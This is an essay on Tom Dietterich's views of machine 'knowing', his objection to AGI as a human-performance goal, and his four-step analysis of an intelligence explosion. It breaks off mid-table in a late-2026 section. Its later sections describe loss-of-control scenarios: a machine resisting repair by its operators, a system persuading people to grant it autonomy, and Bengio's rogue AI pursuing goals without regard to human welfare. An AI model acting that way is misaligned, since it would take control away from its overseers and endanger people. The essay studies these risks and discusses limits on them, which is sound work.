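# Tom Dietterich on AGI, superintelligence and AI hype

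## Who Dietterich is and how he judges words about machines

Thomas G. Dietterich is a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1984, joined Oregon State in 1985 and is now professor emeritus. According to Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, he is best known for ensemble methods, which pool the predictions of several models. He told her he was proudest of MAXQ, a method for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that breaks a long task into a hierarchy of smaller ones.

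He was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2014 to 2016, and before that the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society. The *Computer Science archive* page of arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, lists him as chair of the editorial committee that advises on its computer science section.

His later research is on robust AI, meaning systems that keep working in situations their builders did not foresee. He told Neumann that he was fascinated by how a predictor could have a model of its own competence. He said that the methods of the time gave predictions that were accurate in aggregate but had difficulty estimating how far to trust any single one.

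Alongside this work, Dietterich has argued for years about the words people use for AI, and three terms recur. In 2024 he described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across all tasks, though others define it differently. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Hype is any claim about AI that goes beyond the evidence for it. His objections appear in social-media threads, interviews and a few essays, so the date of each statement matters. But he decides whether a word fits a machine in a fairly consistent way, which he explained on Twitter in December 2018.

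### "Learn", "know" and "reason"

The occasion was a Forbes article by the commentator Kalev Leetaru, who wanted people to stop saying that AI systems learn. In *Does AI Truly Learn*, a summary on the blog of his GDELT Project, he describes deep learning systems as "nothing more than a pile of software code and statistics". (Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple computing units.) He argues that talk of learning and thinking makes people forget the limits of these systems just as the systems are entering medicine and driverless cars.

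Dietterich began his answer with a definition from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. For Simon, a system learns when it changes in a way that lets it do the same task, or others of the same kind, better the next time. This definition is functional, meaning that it depends on what the system does, whatever the system is made of. A spam filter that lets through fewer unwanted messages after training has learned. Leetaru is right that the filter consists of code and statistics, but that explains how it learned and is no reason to avoid calling it learning.

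"Knowing" is harder to define, and for this Dietterich turned to Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electrical circuits through logic up to the program, and someone working at one level can usually ignore those below. In *The Knowledge Level*, his 1980 address as the first president of AAAI, Newell proposed another level above the program. At that level, a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. Its behaviour follows a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The description does not refer to data structures or code. Knowledge is whatever we must attribute to the agent for the law to predict its behaviour correctly.

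The third source was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People playing chess against a computer do this because they cannot trace the program's calculations. They assume it knows the rules and is trying to win, and ask what a good player would do next.

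Dietterich presented Newell as building on Dennett, but Newell described a weaker connection. He said that his idea came from the everyday practice of AI researchers and that Dennett's doctrine "corresponds closely" to it. Newell also noted a disagreement. Dennett's stance belongs to the observer who adopts it, whereas Newell insisted that the levels of a computer system "are not just a point of view" and proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be false. Dietterich's version is closer to Dennett's, because he asks how useful a description is, and that depends on who is using it and for what.

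His example of knowing was a set of keys in a desk drawer. To say that a woman knows the keys are there is to predict that when she needs them she will go to the drawer first, rather than search her coat. The account also applies to machines. If a household robot fetches the keys from the drawer however one asks for them, "It knows where the keys are" is a short and reliable prediction of what the robot will do. If the robot succeeds only when the request is worded in one exact way, its owner will predict wrongly from the same sentence, and a description of the program would be more useful.

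To illustrate "reasoning", Dietterich used the example of a dog that goes to wait at the door once its owner has picked up its collar and leash. Suppose we say the dog worked out that a walk was coming. That explains what it just did, and also predicts that it will do the same at an unusual hour or when a visitor picks up the leash. If those predictions fail, habit was the better description. The word "reasoning" is useful to the extent that the animal or machine can combine facts in ways it has not met before.

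Dietterich asked how useful it is to model a machine as knowing or reasoning, instead of whether it *really* knows or reasons. The answer can be "somewhat", and it can differ from one task to the next. He was guarded about the deep learning of 2018, and in the thread he also warned of hype, brittleness and use in high-risk settings. That judgment was about the networks of the time, and his test has to be applied again to each new system.

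### How the test works in detail

Dietterich had been thinking along these lines since the 1980s. The thread cites a 1986 paper of his, and he discusses the same ideas at length in an early chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. There he uses an agent called Garfield, who is fond of lasagna, to show how an observer would find out what a system knows.

The observer first uses the principle of rationality to infer goals and knowledge from actions. Garfield walks to the refrigerator, opens it, takes out a plate of lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consumes it all. This makes sense if he wants to eat and knows that whatever is in a refrigerator is food, so the observer credits him with that goal and that knowledge. The observer then uses the same principle to predict what Garfield will do. If Garfield sees lasagna across the room, he should walk over and eat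 it.

The chapter acknowledges gaps in the method. The principle does not predict which Garfield will choose if he wants both food and sleep, or which refrigerator he will open first if he comes across several. A more serious difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many different bodies of knowledge. For example, Garfield might believe that the refrigerator is about to explode and that he can prevent this only by eating the contents. An observer rejects that explanation because it conflicts with their own knowledge of refrigerators. In practice, then, people fill out the description by using themselves as the model.

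This seems to me the method's weakest point when the agent is a machine, because a machine's mistakes need not resemble a person's. Someone who sees a program answer a hard question well will naturally assume it knows everything a person would have to know to answer it. Leetaru was worried about this error. Dietterich's test exposes the error without preventing it, because the generous description leads to further predictions that somebody can check.

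The chapter also defines learning, but differently from Simon. Dietterich first sets aside speed by defining a system's knowledge as everything that would show in its behaviour if it had unlimited time and memory to work out what to do. The system has learned "at the knowledge level" if its knowledge at a later time is different from, and preferably larger than, its knowledge at an earlier time.

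He tries this on a program whose task is to decide whether one object can safely stand on another. The program starts with a full but slow theory of the matter. From one example, an object of volume 3 and density 2 on top of an object of volume 5 and density 4, it constructs a proof that the stack is safe and extracts a shortcut: $x$ can go on $y$ if

$$\text{volume}(x) \times \text{density}(x) < \text{volume}(y) \times \text{density}(y).$$

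In the example, that is 6 against 20. The program is much faster from then on, but with unlimited time it could have answered every such question from the start, so at the knowledge level it has learned nothing. A plain database is the opposite case. Once someone types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can answer that Socrates is mortal. By the chapter's definition this makes it a learning system, though few people would call it one.

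Under Simon's definition, which includes gains in efficiency, the stacking program would count as learning. Dietterich concluded that there are two kinds of learning, one that makes a system more efficient and one that gives it new knowledge, and that researchers need different methods for each. He did not call either definition the true one. A functional definition can settle an argument about a word only after the people arguing say which function they care about.

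### "Understand" and "sentient"

In 2019 the argument moved on to "understanding", and Dietterich joined in with a blog post and then a podcast interview. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, also took part. According to the show notes, TWIML's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019), Dietterich counts even the narrowest examples as understanding. The notes don't give his reasoning, but the position is what one would expect from the 2018 thread. If understanding means responding appropriately, a system can understand a small range of requests and nothing outside it. On this view, anyone who asks whether a system understands also has to specify what it is supposed to understand.

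He took a similar line on "sentient" on June 12, 2022. The day before, as Language Log's *Sentient AI* records, the Washington Post had run a story about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had come to life. Curtis and Savulescu, in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, report that Lemoine was on leave after publishing his conversations with the chatbot, and that Google strongly denied LaMDA had any capacity for sentience. Dietterich treated sentience as a matter of degree rather than as a yes-or-no question. He started from a thermostat, which senses only the temperature of a room and acts on it. Starting there means having to say what else a more complicated system senses and responds to, and that is easier to answer about LaMDA than whether it had come to life.

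This approach works less well for "sentient" than it did for "learn". Many people who ask whether a machine is sentient want to know whether it can feel anything, especially pain, and a scale of sensing does not obviously measure that. A thermostat may rank near the bottom of that scale and feel nothing at all, and a machine could rank much higher without being any closer to feeling.

### The Chinese Room

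That worry is a special case of the main objection to functional tests, that they may miss a difference between real and apparent understanding. The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Searle, who published it in 1980, the year of Newell's address. TWIML lists it among the resources for the 2019 episode. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

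Newell's account allowed for this kind of objection. He acknowledged that the knowledge level assumes a system's knowledge is *about* things in the world without explaining how it comes to be so, and he left that explanation to the levels below.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Other defenders ask what further evidence anyone could want. The essay *Do large language models understand us?* holds that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", and that we can learn about another being's inner state only by interacting with it. Interaction is also our evidence that other people understand.

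The phrase "in any falsifiable sense" matters because it leaves open that there could be some other sense, one on which no observation would bear. How much that matters depends on why one is asking. A hospital deciding whether to trust a diagnostic program needs to know whether the program's grasp of the subject will hold up on unusual patients. If that grasp is only apparent, the program's behaviour will show it sooner or later, and a wide enough functional test can find it. Searle's room is different because, by construction, its answers never reveal a lack of understanding. Its lack of "real" understanding makes no difference to someone who wants to rely on the answers, but it may be the whole question for someone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind or can be wronged, and Dietterich's test can't help answer that.

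In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) leaves open whether AI might become a knower in its own right as well as a tool for human knowers. He also notes that many AI systems are opaque. This is a practical argument for Dietterich's approach, because we can test a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings.

The test for any term is what using it lets us predict. If we say a robot "knows where the keys are," we can predict where it will go. Someone who calls a system an AGI should likewise be able to say what the system will do that a listener could not have predicted without the label.

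## Why he objects to human performance as the measure of AGI

Dietterich's own complaint about AGI concerns what the word tells people to build. On April 17, 2024, he described AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across all tasks, and in the first two posts of a six-post thread he argued against it in three steps:

1. AGI defines intelligence entirely by human performance.
2. It therefore ranks the things people already do well as the most important things to build.
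3. Those may be neither what we want nor what we need.

The first step holds even though the description lets a machine exceed people. Suppose the list of tasks includes one that nobody can do, such as hunting moths by sonar. Human performance on that task is nil, so every machine at least matches it. Only tasks that people can do therefore affect whether a machine qualifies.

The second step depends on people having adopted AGI as a goal, not just defined it, and some have. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's $1 billion investment would support it in building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. For a company with that goal, a task matters because people can do it, regardless of how much good would come from having a machine do it.

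The third step is a judgment about value, and Dietterich's research gives examples. In Oberlin College's *Running to the Noise, Episode 23*, a podcast from after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, he discussed how to stop an invasive species from taking over. No human expert knows the right answer, so nobody can train a program by showing it correct decisions. Instead, researchers build a simulation in which the program tries strategies and learns which work best. For wildfire, he and his colleagues combined existing simulators, including one from the US Forest Service, to compare ways of managing the land. Human performance is a poor target for these problems because people want help where they do badly.

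In an October 2024 discussion that AIhub (2024) published, he said that if he were betting, the big money would be "made in atoms", meaning biology and materials science, more than in language. He expected the largest improvements in simulations of weather and molecules, where new models already let researchers cover time spans about a hundred times longer than before. Nobody does such calculations unaided, so they would be unlikely to appear on a list of human skills.

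Dietterich had already observed in August 2021 that organisations exist because individual humans have limits. A hospital, for example, keeps records because no doctor can remember every patient, and has staff check one another because everyone makes mistakes. A machine that matched one doctor at everything might need the same support. Someone who wanted to improve the hospital could start from those limits rather than from the goal of matching a doctor.

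A defender of AGI could reasonably reply that people can do science and engineering, so a machine that could do everything people do could also write the simulators and redesign the hospital. But AGI would then be valuable mainly for its ability to do research, and there would be no reason to insist on all the other human abilities as well.

### The Turing Test as a precedent

Critics had made a similar case against the Turing Test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Hayes and Ford (1995) wrote in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the test had helped get AI started but had become "a burden to the field". They wanted researchers to reject it and find a more mature description of their goals.

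The Turing Test and AGI both use human performance as the standard. A machine taking the Turing Test has to hide any superhuman ability, since an instant answer to a long multiplication would reveal that it is a machine. A machine can have such abilities and still count as AGI, but they don't help it qualify.

Dietterich's comments on the test suggest another reason to ask in advance whether anyone wants the result. Researchers had treated convincing imitation of a person as a milestone for decades, and criminals were among the first to use it. In July 2023 Dietterich told AIhub (2023) that researchers should have expected deepfakes and new cybersecurity problems as soon as machines passed the test, and that he was stunned not to have thought of this himself. He knew a woman who had received a call from people claiming to have kidnapped her daughter. She could talk to a synthetic version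 of her daughter's voice, and it took about an hour to uncover the deception.

### A vague term or a wrong goal

Dietterich's objection is separate from the more common one that AGI has no clear meaning. A goal can be clearly defined and still be the wrong one to pursue, or vague and still worthwhile, like good health. In the 2024 posts, Dietterich supplies a definition himself and objects to where it leads. When he told Oberlin that artificial intelligence is "a banner that is quite confusing", he was talking about the many branches of AI, not about AGI.

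Others have argued that the term is vague. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that definitions differ on whether a system must match people or exceed them, whether it must do so at all tasks or most, and whether only cognitive tasks count. They also differ on whether it matters more that AI can do valuable work or that it can learn new things as efficiently as people do. She notes that these differences once seemed unlikely to matter much in practice. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

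The tasks have changed too, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, she notes, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at an internet-connected computer.

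The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more radical objection. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, and says the term refers to nothing real. If she is right, a more careful definition won't help. In reply, 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) places the term in economics. In that sense, AGI requires only an effect on paid work, not any special ingredient inside the machine.

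### How three definitions fare

OpenAI's charter takes this economic approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and whether AI meets the definition depends on which is counted. The computer scientist David Bau (2026), who counts dollars, thinks AI might have met it "a year or two ago". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that nobody can assess the definition because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

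Togelius (2025) tried to state the economic idea in its most defensible form. The system would need little instruction, perhaps a single example, and would match the quality of an average human professional's work while being fast and cheap enough to compete. This version is much less vague, but Togelius points out that it leaves out physical work and anything nobody has worked out how to make money from. Keeping an ecosystem healthy often falls into the second group, so Dietterich's objection applies to this version as much as to the charter.

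Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels, and they grade a system's performance separately from its generality. The first level above "no AI" is "emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" mean reaching the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means outperforming everyone. Two people who disagree about a system's grade on a given task at least know how to settle it. But the grade is still relative to people, so a program that beat every expert at controlling an invasive species would get the top grade even if it failed to stop the species from taking over.

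The third definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, and each counts for a tenth of a single score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Gary Marcus says he signed the paper because he wanted a better account of what makes a mind flexible and general. He thinks economic definitions mix up cognition with facts about capital and wages. Profit can't be the measure, since iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI.

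A single score makes progress easy to follow but can hide a serious gap. Suppose system A scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, long-term memory storage. Its average is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90.$$

System B scores 90 on all ten, so its average is also 90. If 100 is the human standard, the two systems compare as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90 | 90 |
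| Lowest score | 0 | 90 |
| Abilities at the human standard | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AGI if the standard is "most abilities" | Yes | No |
| AGI if the standard is "all abilities" | No | No |

An office that needs an assistant to remember last month's instructions should choose B. A definition that requires human performance at most abilities would count A as AGI but not B. The example is plausible because Hendrycks and colleagues single out long-term memory storage as a weakness of current systems. The office could find what it needs to know in their ten separate scores, but averaging them loses that information.

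### The case for comparing machines with people

Human performance is still a useful measure. It is familiar, and we know it is attainable because people attain it. It also matters for jobs. An employer thinking of replacing translators with a program has to compare the two, and a government that expects unemployment needs many such comparisons. DeepMind's levels show that researchers can grade them. Dietterich objects to defining intelligence *entirely* by human performance, which is compatible with using it as one measure among several.

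The policy argument supports comparing AI with people in particular jobs better than it supports an overall verdict on AGI. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's declaration of AGI, on any definition, would not be "an actionable event". Industries would still need many complementary innovations, which would take time, before they could use the system productively. On this view, the announcement would give a labour ministry little to act on.

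Dietterich's "all tasks" could mean every task that *any* human can do, or only those that one ordinary person can do. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to definitions of the first kind. No person could meet that standard, since nobody is at once a leading surgeon, composer and physicist.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks measured AI against an individual human and concluded in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they considered three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, for which they could cite a Turing test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second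 is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the leading models had met the first two, and that people don't have to meet the third to be considered intelligent.

Philosophers raised objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same behaviour. Like Searle's Chinese Room, this objection is much more about whether the machine has a mind than about what it can do for its users. Daniel Story's objection is a stronger challenge to using human performance as the measure. Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric when critics object that a machine without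 a body can't do some of those things. If they can leave out motor control because a mind could do without it, they need a principle other than human performance to decide which abilities to include.

Dietterich's wording and theirs can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a machine is AGI, even if both sides agree on everything it can do. A machine that reasons like an expert but can't fold a shirt fails the standard of "all tasks" but may meet the standard of "almost all cognitive tasks".

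### Other proposals for a better goal

Several researchers share Dietterich's conclusion but reach it differently. *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 position paper, lists six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the complaint about vagueness, which the paper calls an "illusion of consensus": people who share a word assume that they share a goal. Another, "presuming value-neutrality", is closer to Dietterich's view. It is the mistake of treating the choice of a goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value. The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals and accept that several may be worthwhile. Dietterich objects to the human standard itself, whereas the paper is about how discussion of AGI affects research, so its advice would apply even to a definition of AGI that didn't refer to humans.

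Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, dispute that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and that people don't notice what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They take this as evidence that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than other people.

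Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two sides disagree about whether "general" describes what a mind could learn with unlimited resources or what it can learn with the resources it has. Dietterich doesn't need to take a side, because even if human intelligence were perfectly general, a copy of it might not be the most useful thing to build.

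They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. A method does well by making assumptions that suit its task, so they expect specialists to do better and argue that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. The theorem supports this less than they suggest, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about often have structure in common. They accept that learning related tasks together can help.

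The paper instead proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks beyond human reach. It would be measured by how fast it acquires new skills. This definition covers the work on molecules and ecosystems that Dietterich cares about. But it still includes every task humans can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful, which is the question Dietterich raised when he asked what we want and need.

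Like them, Dietterich has argued for building AI from separate modules. In *What’s wrong with Large Language Models*, he proposed this as a remedy for faults in these systems, which learn from huge amounts of text. For example, they make false statements and are expensive to update.

### What the label adds when abilities are uneven

AI's abilities are uneven, and a yes or no answer to whether a model is AGI doesn't show that. In their 2026 article, Chen and his co-authors credited the leading models with gold-medal performance at olympiads. Only months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had placed GPT-5 little more than halfway to the standard of a well-educated adult. Whether such models count as AGI depends on the definition.

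The olympiad results count against some of what Dietterich has said about language models. In 2024 he credited them with "incredible breadth, but shallow understanding". He told Oberlin that they came closer to memorising facts and interpolating between them than to going far beyond their data. His example was models that learned to multiply eight-digit numbers but failed at sixteen digits. That is a poor description of a system that can win a gold medal on new problems written for each contest.

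Mathematics also counts against a strong reading of his third step, because people already prove theorems and a machine that does it well is clearly useful to mathematicians. But much of the machine's value lies in going beyond human performance, which a human standard barely measures. If full marks mean matching a well-educated adult, a system that proves a famous conjecture scores no higher in mathematics than one that reliably passes the exams.

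Someone told only that a system was an AGI would probably expect it to be able to remember last month's instructions before it could win an olympiad medal. A short list of the system's strengths and weaknesses would allow better predictions, and adding "AGI" to the list would not improve them.

In *Meeting the Challenges of Research Integrity and Knowledge Assimilation*, a talk at the Newton Institute in March, Dietterich (2026) noted that readers have often relied on fluent writing as a sign that research is sound. AI trained to mimic research papers makes that sign unreliable. Computer-checked proofs largely solve this problem for mathematics, but he asked how human mathematicians could absorb all the new results that AI is likely to bring. A machine that only matched them at proving theorems would give them more results to absorb.

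## Superintelligence and what an intelligence explosion would require

Dietterich's complaint about AGI doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would not be a copy of a person and might well help with problems people handle badly. But he disputes a common account of how such a machine would come about, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same, at increasing speed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about the idea in 1965, and it remains hypothetical.

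According to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Dietterich did not rule out an intelligence explosion but saw no evidence that it was likely. One reason he gave was that machines run out of memory. He had worked on CALO, a personal assistant program funded by the US military's research agency, which could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Very little research was under way on how a machine should forget, and he thought such limits would stop capabilities from growing exponentially. This was a weak argument, since disks get bigger and programs can learn what to delete. In the essay he published the next year, he did not use it and made a much better case.

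### The four steps

*How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015) answered a question that the website Edge put to its contributors that year, "What do you think about machines that think?" It began with the comparison between an intelligence explosion and a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and with enough uranium in one place the reaction keeps itself going. Dietterich joked that for AI to work this way, researchers would have to be handling a kind of "Smartonium". But connecting many AI programs together does not start a chain reaction. An explosion would require a very specific kind of system, one that could carry out four steps and whose successors would repeat them.

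First, the system must experiment on the world, because otherwise it can't get beyond what people already know. Dietterich acknowledged that pure reasoning is sometimes enough in mathematics and parts of physics. In other fields, knowledge grows almost entirely by collecting evidence, which is why physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and engineers build prototypes. He considered this kind of experimentation feasible because a few "automated scientists" already existed.

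Second, the experiments must reveal new structure that makes hard problems easier. Finding the best strategy in a game, proving theorems and working out the shape of a molecule are all "NP-hard" in general. As far as anyone knows, this means that the cost of solving them grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a planner has to make $n$ yes-or-no decisions and can only try every combination. There are $2^n$ of them, so 50 decisions give about $10^{15}$ combinations. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, since $2^{10}$ is roughly a thousand. But suppose the planner discovers that the 50 decisions form five groups of ten, and that no group affects another. It can then solve each group separately, and the number of combinations falls to

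$$5 \times 2^{10} = 5120.$$

Discoveries like this have to keep coming, or each generation of machines will gain very little from the extra speed of its hardware.

Third, the system must use what it has found to design and build new algorithms and computing devices. Dietterich thought this was feasible too, because researchers had already automated the design of algorithms several times.

Fourth, it must give these creations autonomy and resources, so they can run their own experiments and produce even more powerful "offspring". He knew of no system that had done this.

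Dietterich considers only the fourth step dangerous. Almost all the offspring would fail, just as most new software doesn't work the first time. But with enough attempts and enough variation among them, he wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion."

The argument is easiest to overstate at the second step. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases of a problem and usually exact answers. A system that designs chips only needs to improve on the last chip, not find the best possible one, and human engineers make such improvements all the time. Complexity theory therefore gives a reason to expect diminishing returns at some point, but not at the level of human ability in particular.

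### What he would restrict

Dietterich then examined each step for a way to stop the process. The second could fail if people had already found all the useful shortcuts, but he noted that few computer scientists would claim this of their own field. Governments could regulate the third without affecting medical diagnosis, logistics or face recognition, because almost no AI systems of the time designed algorithms or computers. Similar rules had been proposed for synthetic biology, but none had been adopted, and such rules would also be hard to enforce.

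To address the fourth step, Dietterich wanted people to limit the resources that an automated designer can pass on to what it designs, and to withhold autonomy from any system they do not understand and cannot control. Others had objected that a "devious" system could talk people into giving it more. Dietterich replied that this made good science fiction, but that such limits are easy to set in practice, and engineers set them every day when they test new devices.

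If this argument about the mechanism is right, an intelligence explosion will not happen by accident. Superintelligence could still be possible, because ordinary research might get there slowly, with people in charge of every step. The argument also doesn't make the term meaningless. Dietterich used "Superintelligence" himself in the essay's first sentence, and he is not known to have objected to it as he objects to AGI. The term does reasonably well on his own test from 2018, because someone who hears that a machine is superintelligent can predict that it will beat the best specialists in almost any field.

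### Whether greater intelligence makes control harder

In the same year Dietterich, then president of AAAI, wrote about the risks of AI with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a former AAAI president. A first version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared in January, shortly after several famous people warned that AI threatened humanity. In March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported Dietterich's view that a powerful computer would not necessarily gain "superpowers". He thought the biggest risk was that complicated algorithms in cars, rescue robots or weapons would not always work.

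The fuller version came out in October as Dietterich and Horvitz's *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). It lists five kinds of risk that need attention soon: programming errors, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. They named the third after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. They saw many stories about out-of-control superintelligence as variations on this problem, in which people fail to tell a machine properly what they want. A well-designed system would work out what the passenger meant, and ask if it was unsure.

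One early critic, responding to a version with much the same passage, objected that Dietterich and Horvitz had not addressed the main worry, that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem. People can stop and repair a car that misunderstands its passenger, but a machine much cleverer than its operators might anticipate the repair and prevent it. The critic also thought it was inconsistent to call the problem an old one while relying on machines that monitor themselves and know what people consider reasonable, since nobody could build such machines. Dietterich's own research supports this to some extent. He had told GiveWell that the main challenge for a machine that consults people on difficult decisions was ensuring it could tell which decisions were difficult.

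The version the critic quoted placed AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The October article does not contain that phrase, and the best reply to the criticism is also there: Dietterich and Horvitz did consider a machine that keeps redesigning itself. They thought a full intelligence explosion conflicted with what was known about computational complexity, but accepted that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They asked for deeper study of how superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to even a temporary loss of control, and wanted this done even if the risk was very small and far off.

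They also pointed out that a system with access to financial markets, large weapons or machines that make biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This supports limits on access whatever one believes about superintelligence. But it doesn't answer the critic, because neither the article nor the Edge essay explains why limits that work on today's devices would also work on a machine that was better than its operators at getting around them.

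The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio took up that worry in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He began with the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. Such a system would then have advantages over any person, because copies of it could run on many computers and pool what each had learned, and it could read far more than anyone has time for. If it pursued goals of its own that did not include human welfare, it could do catastrophic harm.

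This argument doesn't require the machine to design better successors, so Dietterich's doubts about an explosion don't refute it. Bengio also described how people might give a machine too much autonomy. Someone might do so to cause mass death. More ordinarily, armies and companies might find that more autonomous systems perform better and feel they must use them to keep up with their rivals. An engineer can easily limit what a test device may use, but that doesn't help if a competitor sees an advantage in removing the limit.

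Bengio allowed that researchers might one day learn to align such systems, that is, make their goals match what people want, though they hadn't yet. In a thread about the post that same month, Dietterich agreed that safety work reduces the risk. This fits the Edge essay, where the danger depends on what people decide to build and what they let it do.

### The steps in late 2026

When Dietterich wrote the essay, hardly any AI systems were being used to improve AI. They now do a growing share of that work. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that this could create "a runaway loop".

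The most detailed forecast came on November 10 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

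Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One gets about the same figure by splitting the doubling in proportion on a multiplicative scale:

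$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74.$$

METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation gives an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 2.4, which is a wide range for a forecast's main evidence. The group's most aggressive earlier model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%, and they have not settled why it was wrong. The forecast also uses evidence from outside METR. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave the middle of 2028.

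An intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to shorten the wait for the next, so a single 1.7-fold speed-up is not enough. If a generation that used to take 17 months now takes 10, and every later one also takes 10, progress is faster but steady. If the waits were instead 10 months, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, an endless series of generations would fit into 20 months. Real machines would hit physical limits first, but how far they got would depend largely on Dietterich's second step, and on whether AI kept finding new shortcuts after the easy ones.

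His four steps now look like this:

| Step | Dietterich's view in 2015 | Late 2026 |
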